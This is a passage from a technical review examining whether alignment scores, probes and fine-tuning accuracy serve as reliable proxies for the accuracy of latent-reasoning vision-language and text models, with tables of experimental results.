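The correlation of +0.98 is much less surprising given that the language-modelling head, like the probe, scores each letter with a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer state. When the first answer token is the letter, the model's own method of choosing is therefore one of the classifiers the probe could have learned. The probe learns its weights from 153 questions, and its accuracy is between 1.1 and 8.4 points lower than the model's. Training it also requires the correct letters, and anyone who has those can measure the model's accuracy directly.

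Probe accuracy and model accuracy can differ in principle. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two equally common classes, Z = 0 and Z = 1. The hidden state is simply Z, and the model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2. Since class 1 scores either −2 or −1, the model always chooses class 0 and is right half the time, while a probe on the hidden state would be right every time.

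They also found large differences in practice. Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, had to recall which of several items had been paired with a name. At the end of its training, it got 272 of 400 trials wrong, and a probe on a selected layer identified the correct item in 225 of those errors. The advantage disappeared at the last hidden state before the output. On 193 errors in another set of trials, a decoder that read this state was right 14.0% of the time, and one that read only the model's scores was right 18.1% of the time. The training sets were small, but this fits the view that a probe on the last state mostly measures the output again.

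Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that the answer-state probe is circular because it repeats the accuracy test, and they make three replies. First, cosine also uses hidden states, yet ranks the models in the opposite order. But cosine uses the states at the latent positions, on different questions and under teacher forcing, so its ranking can't answer the objection. Second, they argue that if the probe measured general competence, the latent probe should also correlate with accuracy, and it barely does. But the objection concerns only the state that emits the answer. Third, they cite the random-letter control, which shows at most that the probe's success doesn't come from its own capacity.

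### The same two clusters

The probe correlations depend on the contrast between the two designs just as the cosine correlation does. The last column of this table is calculated here from the published figures for the three single-block models, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it:

| Correlation with V\*Bench accuracy | All five models | Three single-block models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.94 | +0.73 |
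| Answer-state probe | +0.98 | +0.01 |
| Latent probe | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| G | +0.86 | −0.79 |
| Question-word probe | +0.90 | −0.39 |

Within the single-block group, the answer-state probe has no linear relation to accuracy, and G's correlation with accuracy has the wrong sign. The latent probe, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unrelated to accuracy, has the strongest positive correlation. As with cosine, three models are too few to establish any of these relations, and each answer-state probe has a standard error of two to three points. The results also change with the benchmark. In the same three models, the answer-state probe correlates with BLINK accuracy at +0.85.

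When Zhang and colleagues removed one model at a time, the answer-state correlation never fell below 0.969, but this check has the same weakness as it had for cosine. Controlling for the question-word probe left a correlation of +0.93, which is very weak evidence with five models and a third variable to adjust for. The question-word probe itself predicts accuracy slightly better than G does, although the latents can't have influenced the states it reads.

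The strongest claim for PRISM is that G predicts how much a model relies on its latents. Across the five models, G correlates at −0.77 with the change in accuracy after the latents are zeroed, so models with a larger G tend to lose more accuracy. But among the single-block models, the correlation is +0.14.

G is also hard to interpret as a quality score, because it falls both when the answer state gets worse and when the latent gets better. It would be near zero for a model with the complete answer in its latents, but also for a model with no information about the answer in either state. A developer who chose the model with the largest G would avoid both progressive models here, but would prefer LVR to the slightly more accurate N-LVR, partly because N-LVR's latent reveals more about the answer.

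### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. To test whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected word prediction.

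*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the same difference in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, a distance, and which bracket was at the top of the stack, which is the one to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but blocking the attention link that supplies the top of the stack made performance collapse. Belinkov also describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which adjusting hidden states with a probe's gradients improved a language model's performance on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement. Probes sometimes find information that the model uses, but their accuracy doesn't show when they have done so.

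Using probes, Liang and Pan could read s₂ from all six latents in their model's latent block. When they replaced the first latent's state with one from a problem that had a different s₂, the model switched to that problem's answer in 80.1% of cases. The same replacement at the sixth latent never produced a switch. PRISM probes the last latent in the block, which in this model would be the position where a replacement has no effect.

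## Why training leaves the supervised states unused

An alignment loss is supposed to put useful visual information into the latents, yet the replacement tests suggest that most models answer without using that information. Researchers have proposed four reasons. The oracle latents may only repeat what the model already gets from the image. The answer loss may be equally low whether or not the model uses its latents. The two losses may compete, so that the latents improve while the model learns to ignore them. Or the alignment loss may mainly change parameters that the whole model shares. All four explanations could be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

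### Targets that repeat the image

In the umbrella example, the oracle latent is the embedding of a patch of the photograph, which the model has already received. LanteRn encodes the relevant crop separately and averages it down to a few vectors, which loses detail. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that such a copy adds too little for a model to learn to use it, and tested this by retraining LanteRn on three kinds of data.

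The experiment used LanteRn's usual training set, minus the roughly 30% of examples that a much larger model could answer without the image. One model trained normally, with oracle latents and the alignment loss. A comparison model trained on the same questions with the alignment loss weighted at zero and with pause tokens, which are placeholders that give a model extra positions to compute in but carry no information.

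In the second dataset, the researchers masked the relevant region of the main image but still computed the oracle latents from the intact crop, so a model could learn the umbrella's colour only from the latents.

The third dataset contains puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. The model receives a shape, a rotated copy of it and a new shape, and must choose which of four options shows the new shape after the same rotation. The oracle latents come from a helper image that shows the rotation. The dataset has 4,000 puzzles for training and 400 for testing.

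The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash means that the paper reports no result:

| Latents at test time | Original images | Region masked | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct oracle | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Model's own | – | – | 33 |
| Pause tokens (separately trained model) | 79 | 59 | 34 |

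On the original images, the model with perfect latents did no better than the model trained without latents. Masking the region lowered the pause-token model's score by 20 points, and correct oracle latents restored 16 of them. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the remaining four to detail lost in averaging. They give the size of the held-out set as 300 questions in one place and 5,000 in another. Even with 300, the gap of 14 to 16 points between correct and uninformative latents would be far too large to be due to chance.

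The rotation puzzles are a more realistic test because the input contains everything needed to solve them. The model could work out the rotated shape itself, but this is evidently hard, since the pause-token model scored only 34%. Correct oracle latents raised accuracy to 86%. The helper image makes the puzzles much easier because the model then mostly has to match its shape to one of the options.

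These results are the best evidence for any of the four explanations, because the researchers changed the data and reliance on the latents changed as a result. They also help show when an alignment score could be a good proxy. In the rotation puzzles, replacing the model's own latents with perfect ones raises accuracy by 53 points. On ordinary crops, perfect latents give no improvement over pause tokens, so a better match can add little accuracy. Even for the puzzles, no one has measured accuracy with partly correct latents, so how it changes between a poor match and a perfect one is unknown.

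Informative targets also create a problem, because the model has to produce them itself at inference. When the puzzle model used its own latents, it did no better than the pause-token model. Its latents had collapsed so far that the correct oracle was among the ten nearest in 2.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% by chance. With masked images, the model can't reliably produce the right latent because the pixels it needs are missing.

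A latent that the model generates from the image and question can't add information to them. It can only save later computation by making explicit something that is hard to compute. The most useful targets are therefore likely to be hard to predict, while a crop is easier to predict but saves little computation.

The puzzles also show why raw cosine would be a poor measure of progress. Their oracle latents have an average cosine of 0.90 with one another, so by the earlier formula, a model that always output the best constant vector would score √0.90, or about 0.95, without rotating anything.

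### The route that already exists

An experiment by Park and colleagues helps explain why a model can do without a copy of the image. They stopped the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B at an intermediate layer and passed only some of its hidden states to the layers above. The model scored 75.9% on V\*Bench with the states for both the image and the question, and 75.4%, or one fewer correct answer, with the states for the question's words alone.

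The question states already contained the information the model needed from the image. When the researchers computed these states without the image, accuracy fell to 35.6%, about the level of guessing, and adding raw visual features to them didn't help.

This route to the answer exists before latent training begins. A model that starts from Qwen2.5-VL can already answer the umbrella question from the states of words such as "umbrella" and "bicycle", and training on latents has to improve on that. The result also fits the earlier probes, which could often decode the answer from the question's words before the model had produced any latents. Park and colleagues ran the test on the untuned model, so it doesn't prove that the trained models keep using this route.

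### The same loss with or without the latents

Luo and colleagues locate the problem in the objective. They write the answer loss as

L_text = −log p(y | q, v, t, z)

where q is the question, v the image, t the text so far, z the latent and y the correct output.

Suppose one model reads the umbrella's colour from its latent and another reads it from the image. Both give "blue" a probability of 0.9, so both have a loss of 0.105. If someone replaced the latent with one showing a red umbrella, only the first model would change its answer. Ordinary training never includes such a swap, so we can't tell from the loss which of the two models training has produced. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

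In the notation of information theory, Luo and colleagues describe a model that ignores its latents by the condition

I(y; z | q, v, t) = 0

In words, someone who already knows the question, the image and the text so far learns nothing more about the model's output from the latent. The value is given as "approximately zero" because a real model may still depend slightly on the latent.

The model computes z from q, v and t, so fixing those three also fixes the latent z, which then adds no information. Under normal operation the expression is therefore zero for every model, including one that reads everything from its latent. It distinguishes the two models only if z can vary while q, v and t stay fixed, as in a swap.

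For example, a researcher could keep the photograph of the blue umbrella and insert a blue or a red latent with equal probability. If both models answer with certainty, the expression equals 1 bit for the model that reads its latent and 0 for the model that reads the image. This matches Luo and colleagues' verbal explanation of the condition, that the output distribution stays the same whatever the latent is.

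Adding an alignment loss doesn't remove the ambiguity. The loss compares z with the oracle latent and involves no later computation, so a latent can match its oracle perfectly and still have no effect on the answer.

Luo and colleagues add that a model in this state tends to stay there. The answer loss trains the latent z through its derivative with respect to z. If changing z doesn't change the output, that derivative is zero and the answer loss no longer improves the latent. The second training stage no longer uses the alignment loss, so nothing else shapes the latent's contents.

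This argument shows only that training can end with unused latents. The same loss is equally compatible with a model that relies on its latents, and LanteRn came to rely on them in the masked-image and puzzle experiments under the same kind of joint loss. The data seem to have a large influence on which outcome training reaches.

### Better latents in an untrained model

In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a case in which improving the latents apparently helped, which suggests that the latents are not simply worthless. They followed an LVR-style model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, through joint training. The alignment loss fell steadily and the latents became more similar to the relevant parts of the image, but accuracy fluctuated, and after 2,500 steps it was only back to its level at step 500.

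They then inserted latents from successive checkpoints into the original model, which had not trained on latents. Its accuracy rose with the latents from each later checkpoint. Latents that matched their targets better also led to better answers, so the alignment proxy correctly indicated answer quality in this experiment.

The researchers conclude that joint training "silences" useful latents. They argue that the answer loss favours a shortcut through the image and pushes the latents toward merely marking the end of the latent block. When they passed the first latent through the language-modelling head, the score for the closing marker rose during training until it far exceeded the scores for words related to the answer. Attention also shifted from the latents to the image.

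Halving the weight on the answer loss doubles the relative weight of the alignment loss. After 500 steps, a model trained this way gave the closing marker a lower score and was more accurate than the model with the original weight. This result is consistent with the two losses competing, but it is a single comparison, and the paper doesn't report the angle between their gradients.

The attention maps are weaker evidence, because attention to a latent is a poor measure of its use. In Viveiros and colleagues' tests of LVR, 1.8% of the answer tokens' attention went to the model's own latents and 2.8% went to vectors of zeros, which contain no information.

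The value of a latent may depend on the model that receives it. This would explain the seemingly conflicting results of the donation experiment and the replacement tests, in which even perfect oracle latents did little for trained models. Suppose latents add r × q points of accuracy, where q is their quality and r is how strongly the receiving model relies on them. If joint training raises q from 0.2 to 0.8 but lowers r from 10 to 1, the contribution falls from 2 points to 0.8. If the improved latents are instead donated to an unchanged model, r stays at 10 and the contribution rises from 2 points to 8.

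Zhang, Tao and colleagues found some evidence of such a difference between receivers. In two trained versions of LVR, removing, disturbing or swapping the latents changed accuracy by at most one point on two benchmarks. They also froze the original model's weights and optimised latents separately for each question. Swapping those latents between questions lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on a benchmark of visual illusions and hallucinations and by 7.0 points on MMVP. So the original model can respond to the latents' content, at least when the latents have been tailored to it.

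The donation result may have a less interesting explanation, though. A model that has never trained on latents has also never received its own last-layer states as input. Alignment training makes these vectors more like image embeddings, which the original model processes all the time. Its accuracy could rise just because later latents disrupt it less, even if they contain nothing about the particular photograph. This is a serious possibility because other researchers found severe collapse in LVR's latents.

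Donating latents from the wrong question at each checkpoint would test the familiarity explanation. If accuracy rose just as much, familiarity would explain the result, but if it rose only with latents from the right question, their contents would have to matter. The paper reports no such control, and it plots the donation results without giving the underlying numbers.

Even the right contents might not be purely visual, because the later donors had trained longer on question answering and their latents could carry some of what they had learned about the answers. Pairing every donor checkpoint with every receiving checkpoint would show how much of the change comes from better latents and how much from the receiving model no longer using them.

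For now, the experiment gives some support for using alignment to measure how useful a latent could be to a fixed receiver. But a developer needs to know how accurate the jointly trained model is, and in the same experiment that accuracy did not follow the alignment score.

### The information-bottleneck reading

Zhang and colleagues, whose five models produced the inverted correlation, interpret the joint loss through the information bottleneck. This is a theory of what a good intermediate representation should keep and discard. It looks for a representation Z of the input X that minimises

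L_IB = β · I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

The first term measures how much information Z retains about the input, and the second measures how much it contains about the answer Y. The constant β sets the penalty for each retained bit.

Suppose the umbrella has one of four equally likely colours (2 bits) and one of two patterns (1 bit), and stands in front of one of eight backgrounds (3 bits). The question asks only about colour. With β = 0.5, four possible representations score as follows, and lower is better:

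| Representation | Bits about the image | Bits about the answer | L_IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Crop of the umbrella | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Colour alone | 2 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Constant vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crop is better than the whole image because it drops the background without losing the colour. Zhang and colleagues argue that the alignment loss works in the same way, indirectly compressing the image by pulling the latent toward the embedding of a small, relevant region. The cross-entropy loss is supposed to complement this by rewarding information about the answer.

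In a true bottleneck, however, the answer has to come from Z alone. A latent reasoning model can also use the image. Its cross-entropy therefore rewards information in X and Z together:

I(X, Z; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X)

If X includes the whole input, the last term is zero, because the model computes Z from X. The cross-entropy does not require the latent itself to contain the answer. Luo and colleagues describe the same gap, and Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why cosine can miss what matters. In their view, cosine measures how well the compression worked but not where the model keeps the information it uses.

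The theory's claim about compression is less convincing. A constant vector compresses the image completely, yet its cosine with the oracles is lower than a perfect copy's. An accurate latent therefore has a higher cosine than a collapsed one because it retains more about the image. A close match doesn't guarantee compression either, since a continuous vector could encode the answer letter in differences too small to noticeably affect the squared error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't directly bound I(X; Z) and call the theory "interpretive scaffolding".

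The reading explains why alignment and accuracy need not move together. They write that the correlation is "free to run in any direction", which would fit a value of zero as well as −0.94, so the inversion needs a further cause.

### Shared parameters and the missing controls

Zhang and colleagues propose that the cause is the auxiliary loss's effect on the rest of the model. The weights that produce a latent also process the image, the question and the answer. A training step that moves the latent toward the umbrella's embedding therefore changes how the model handles everything else, even if the answer never depends on the latent. They say the loss reshapes the language model rather than its latents.

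They reach this view largely by elimination. Changing the latents' contents barely affects accuracy, but the five models differ by up to 14.6 points, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This conclusion is premature, because the progressive models' longer latent blocks could also lower accuracy.

Two kinds of training run would test the claim. The first would set the alignment weight λ to zero from the first step and keep the same latent blocks and data. If a progressive model trained this way still scored about 57% on V\*Bench, the alignment loss could not be responsible for the low score. If it scored about 70%, the loss would be the likely cause. D-LVR is not this test, because its training began with the alignment loss and it has a single latent block.

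The other run would keep the loss but shuffle its targets, so that the umbrella question might get the embedding of a dog from another photograph. The model could then learn little more from the loss than what image embeddings have in common. If accuracy still fell as far as before, the damage would not depend on matching the right region, whereas no drop would mean that the correct targets contribute to it. Zhang and colleagues report neither run for any of their designs.

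They also give no score for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether training improved the model. Zhang, Tao and colleagues measured the untuned model at 55.7% on MMVP, while the five trained models scored 48.0% to 50.0%. The two groups marked answers differently, so the comparison is rough. But fine-tuning may have made all five models worse on this benchmark, and some of the differences between their scores may reflect how much worse each became.

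### What plain fine-tuning achieves

Some of the missing evidence exists for other models. The pause-token experiments come closest to a run with λ at zero, because both versions of LanteRn had extra positions and trained on the same questions. If the alignment loss had changed the shared weights in a way that affected accuracy, the version trained with it should have scored differently from the pause-token version even without useful latents. With uninformative latents, the version trained with the loss scored 78% to 80% on the original images and 59% to 61% with the region masked, while the pause-token version scored 79% and 59%. On the puzzles, the version trained with the loss scored 33% with its own latents, and the pause-token version scored 34%. The loss seems to have had almost no net effect on LanteRn's accuracy through the weights.

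Ordinary fine-tuning, with no latents or pause tokens, is a less exact control but tests whether the whole method adds anything. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Visual CoT and compared it with LVR:

| Model | V\*Bench (%) | MMVP (%) | BLINK (%) | MME-RealWorld-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.6 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.6 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
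| LVR | 81.2 | 71.0 | 51.8 | 51.3 |

LVR beats plain fine-tuning by one question on V\*Bench. It does worse on MMVP and BLINK but 6.6 points better on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where plain fine-tuning harmed the model. The difference on MME-RealWorld-Lite could come from training with latents or from other differences between the training runs, and the fine-tuned model comes from a single run.

*Beyond Visual Memory* offers a closer comparison, because its supervised models used the same data, base model and hyperparameters. On V\*Bench, it reports 81.7% for plain fine-tuning, 80.6% for ILVR, 79.6% for Monet before reinforcement learning and 82.2% for its own method, MVH. Averaged over four benchmarks, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63.5% to 65.8%, and the latent methods reached between 66.5% and 67.8%, which is 0.7 to 2.0 points more than plain fine-tuning.

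Much of that advantage comes from one high-resolution benchmark, HRBench-8K, where plain fine-tuning scored 61.6% and MVH 67.1%. The paper's marker experiments suggest that entering and leaving a latent block can help even when the block is empty, so a gain like this doesn't have to come from the alignment loss, whether through the latents or the weights.

A large improvement over an untuned model is even weaker evidence that a trained model uses its latents. Luo and colleagues used Mirage's recipe to train a model that averaged 59.7% over nine benchmarks, up from 48.9% for the base model, but disturbing its latents did not lower its accuracy. They suggest that latent blocks may still help by adding computation, dividing the reasoning into steps or changing how the model attends to the image.

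Their results suggest a simpler explanation for most of the gain, which is that the training data overlaps with the benchmarks. Three of the nine benchmarks, which test maze planning, visual editing and spatial reasoning, come from datasets that were also in the training mixture, and accuracy on the maze task rose from 9.3% to 74.8%. Without those three, the average gain falls from 10.8 points to about 1.5. Luo and colleagues do not include a model fine-tuned on the same mixture without latents, so even the remaining gain may come from the data.

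### Irrelevant cues that helped

An older experiment shows what a control trained on the wrong targets can reveal. Around 2019, several methods for visual question answering added a loss that trained models to rely on the image regions people considered relevant. The methods did well on a benchmark whose common answers differ from those in the training data, and their developers attributed this to better use of the image.

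In 2020 Robik Shrestha, Kushal Kafle and Christopher Kanan repeated the training with irrelevant and random regions, and accuracy improved about as much as with the relevant ones. They concluded that the extra loss worked as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it made the models less likely to answer from the wording of the question alone, such as by saying "yellow" whenever a question mentioned a banana. A simpler regulariser that used no marked regions did nearly as well as the best methods of the time.

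This is the kind of effect Zhang and colleagues have in mind, in which an auxiliary loss changes accuracy for a reason unrelated to its stated purpose. The 2020 result makes their account plausible, but that effect was an improvement, and the researchers could identify it only because they had trained models on the wrong regions. The nearest comparisons for latent reasoning, with pause tokens and plain fine-tuning, mostly show differences of a few points in either direction. None of them uses a progressive design, so the shared-parameter explanation of the 13-point loss remains a guess.

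## Similar failures in language models: latent steps, fine-tuning scores and reward models

Latents in vision-language models could usually add little, because the models could already answer from the image. Small language models solve few arithmetic word problems without working through the steps, so text models are a fairer test of whether supervising intermediate states can help. Developers of text models also rely on proxies later, when they choose a fine-tuned model for reinforcement learning and when they choose a reward model to train it with.

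### Two ways to supervise a latent step

Much of this research uses GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 arithmetic problems with short written solutions. One problem asks how many of a company's 600 employees got neither a promotion nor a bonus, if 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus. Its solution has four steps:

- 600 × 30/100 = 180
- 600 × 10/100 = 60
- 180 + 60 = 240
- 600 − 240 = 360

Latent chain-of-thought replaces these steps with a few vectors, which takes less time than writing every token.

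CODI, the method behind Liang and Pan's small text model, jointly trains one language model to write out the steps and to produce latents in their place. An extra loss pulls the latent version's hidden state at the start of the answer towards its counterpart in the written version. No term in the loss specifies what an individual latent should contain.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes how SIM-CoT adds such a term. It uses an auxiliary decoder, a second language model used only during training. For the employee problem, the decoder receives the first latent and has to write "600 × 30/100 = 180". The latent must contain the step but can represent it in any form the decoder can learn to read. An alignment loss is stricter because it also fixes the form.

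Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared the two kinds of loss. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and recorded its best accuracy (in per cent) on the GSM8K test problems:

| Main training | No loss on the latents | Match an embedding of the step | Reconstruct the step's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 18.3 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
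| Steps replaced one at a time | 31.2 | 23.2 | 34.9 |

The model scored 18.7% without reasoning and 43.1% with written reasoning. In the second row, training starts from the written solution and replaces one more step with a latent every three epochs (passes through the data). The model has to predict the remaining written steps from the latents, so the latents must contain information useful for those steps. This schedule alone added about 13 points. Reconstruction added another 3.7 points, or 7.9 with two latents per step.

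Matching an embedding lowered accuracy by eight points, or more than 100 of the 1,319 test problems. Part of the drop is explained by the target, which is the average of the embeddings of the step's tokens and therefore ignores their order. "600 − 240 = 360" and "600 − 360 = 240" have the same target, although their results differ. When the researchers trained a model to answer from the correct target vectors alone, it reached only 41.2% accuracy. A model that received the correct steps as text could copy the last result.

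This failure is in the same direction as in the five vision-language models, where training towards a reference vector was associated with lower accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of an inverted score. Chen, Leong and colleagues don't report how closely each model matched its targets, and they tried only one weight on the loss. Perfect targets gave 41.2% and the trained model reached 23.2%, so a closer match might still have helped among models trained this way.

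The results also depend heavily on tuning. Resetting the optimiser whenever a new latent was added raised accuracy from 24.7% to 31.2%, a larger gain than reconstruction gave with one latent per step.

Reconstruction loss looks like a better proxy. Chen, Leong and colleagues froze their trained models and trained a new decoder to recover the written steps from the latents. Methods whose steps were easier to recover also tended to be more accurate. They conclude that the information in the latents strictly limits accuracy, but a handful of training methods on one small model is too little evidence for that claim. Their test also favours models that had already trained with a decoder.

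The first row of the table is a reason for caution about even this loss, because adding reconstruction to answer-only training made no difference to accuracy. In an appendix, the researchers suggest that these latents held enough information for their own decoder, but that the model still answered without using them. This seems hard to reconcile with their main analysis, in which the new decoder recovered little from the same latents. If the appendix is right, a good reconstruction score was uninformative in that setting.

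### Where step supervision clearly helps

LOTUS, a method from Fan and colleagues, gives the clearest positive result. It places 150 latents between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with each block corresponding to one written step. The latents pass through the whole model repeatedly, which refines all of them in parallel. After the last pass, the language-modelling head must decode each latent into the correct token of the corresponding step.

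On Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, Fan and colleagues kept this design fixed and changed only the supervision:

| Supervision of the latents | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (answer loss only) | 63.3 |
| CODI's loss at one position | 64.4 |
| Tokens of the written steps | 70.0 |

Step supervision raised accuracy by 6.7 points, or about 88 problems. Over three random seeds, the supervised model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. With written reasoning, the model scored 71.5%, but the reasoning phase took 2.5 times as long. Without reasoning, it scored 38.3%. That gap of more than 30 points is probably why supervision can help here. As in the rotation puzzles, the intermediate steps contain work that the model can't easily do when it goes straight from question to answer.

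The content of the target matters in LOTUS too. Accuracy fell to 49.7% with one latent per block instead of 25, but was already 67.5% with five. LOTUS cuts each written step to the width of its block, so the single latent was trained only on the step's first token, which carries almost no information about the step's result. Narrow blocks also give the model fewer positions to compute in, so the poorer targets may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

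Chen, Leong and colleagues found an even larger gain on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems that require several deductions. Latents trained only on the answer scored 78.6%, the same score as with no reasoning. Replacing the written steps one at a time raised the score to 97.4%, well above the 80.8% for written reasoning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a looser kind of matching called PMPS. It learns a set of reference vectors, or prototypes, and describes each latent and each token of the written solution by its resemblance to them. The loss is low when the latents together predict the descriptions of the written tokens, and the reverse. No latent has to stand for one particular step. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems, in per cent:

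| Base model | CODI | SIM-CoT | PMPS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.2 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 67.5 |

SIM-CoT beat CODI by 1.5 to 3.8 points, and PMPS beat SIM-CoT by 1.2 to 3.4. The order is the same for all four base models, which is more persuasive than any single difference. The sizes of the gains are less certain. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, Li and colleagues report that SIM-CoT beat CODI by 7.1 points (61.4% to 54.3%), while Fan and colleagues report a gain of 1.5 (62.3% to 60.8%). Latent methods still fall far behind written reasoning on harder competition problems, where the same Llama model scored 8.8% with CODI, 11.0% with PMPS and 21.0% with written reasoning.

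PMPS also shows that structure helps only up to a point. Early in training, it favours matches between latents and written tokens at similar relative positions. GPT-2 did best with a mild preference and Llama-3.2-1B with a stronger one, but both lost accuracy when the preference was strengthened further.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older methods to latents that resemble one another within a single response. In CODI, the average cosine similarity was 0.69 among latents at odd positions and 0.80 among those at even positions, but only 0.25 between the two groups. In SIM-CoT, the last three latents were the most alike, at 0.81, because 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, which leaves the final latents with no step to reconstruct.

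Variety among latents is not a reliable quality score either. SIM-CoT is more accurate than CODI, but its latents are less varied. CODI's figures give an average cosine similarity of 0.45 over all pairs of latents, while even the three most varied of SIM-CoT's six latents average 0.59.

Teacher forcing can also distort a score in text, as a comparison by Fan and colleagues shows. They trained a second version of LOTUS whose supervision goes through an auxiliary decoder. The standard version's latents ranked the correct token of the written step first 70.9% of the time. For the decoder version, the figure was 84.3% when the decoder received the correct earlier tokens and 64.5% when it had to use its own. The decoder version therefore looks much better or somewhat worse than the standard one, depending on the measurement, although the two versions' answers are almost equally accurate, at 70.0%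 and 69.9%.

### Fine-tuning scores before reinforcement learning

A reasoning model usually learns to reproduce written solutions in supervised fine-tuning before it goes through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so developers often fine-tune several candidates and continue with the most accurate one. They are using accuracy before reinforcement learning as a proxy for accuracy after it.

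Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this proxy on hundreds of models, using over a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in different ways, trained them with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation between three scores taken before reinforcement learning and the accuracy reached after it:

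| What differed in fine-tuning | Model | Accuracy of one answer | Loss on held-out solutions | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of training examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of training examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

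Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Dashes appear where the models trained on different kinds of examples, because held-out loss can't be used to compare them. The held-out column uses predictions fitted to the loss, so its correlations are positive even though a lower loss is better.

Overall, accuracy is a weak proxy here, but it still points in the right direction. If the scores were normally distributed, the better-scoring of two random candidates would also finish ahead about 78% of the time at a rank correlation of 0.75, and about 90% of the time at 0.95. In a linear fit for the Llama models, accuracy after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the final result.

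The proxy is least reliable when a developer optimizes heavily for it. Mistral models trained on the same data eight times scored higher after fine-tuning than those trained on it twice, but lower after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. These solutions resemble what the model already writes, so its score improves quickly, but it gains less from reinforcement learning. In most of the experiments, though, two passes through half the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so repetition isn't harmful in itself.

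Qwen3-4B comes closest to an inversion. Fine-tuning for more epochs left it far more accurate than the base model, but lowered its accuracy after reinforcement learning. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of examples instead, the final accuracy hardly changed. They left Qwen out of the correlation tables because its final scores were so close together, so the tables cover only the two models for which fine-tuning accuracy predicts final accuracy moderately well. Qwen seems to be the model for which it predicts worst.

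### A worked example of pass@N

Pass@64 predicts the final result better than accuracy because the two can move in opposite directions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in N independent attempts is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. For a single question, a higher p always gives a higher pass@N. With two questions this is no longer true of the averages.

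Suppose that early in training a model has a 5% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. Later it has a 20% chance on one and 0.1% on the other, so its average accuracy has risen from 5% to about 10%. With 16 attempts per question, the early model solves each question at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%. The later model does so with probability 1 − 0.8^16 = 97% on the easy question and 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6% on the hard one, so its average is 49%, down from 56%.

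| Attempts per question | Early model (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 61.3 |

The later model wastes most of its extra attempts on a question it would have solved anyway, and it now almost never produces the correct answer to the other question.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, observed this in a real training run. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition problems, training it to give the answer directly without reasoning, and tested it on 500 others:

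| Epoch | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@4k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

This is a clearer proxy inversion than the one in the vision-language models. Across the four checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@256 correlate at −0.96, and their rankings are exactly reversed. All four checkpoints come from one run, so differences in design cannot explain the pattern. The researchers found the same effect in a 70-billion-parameter model.

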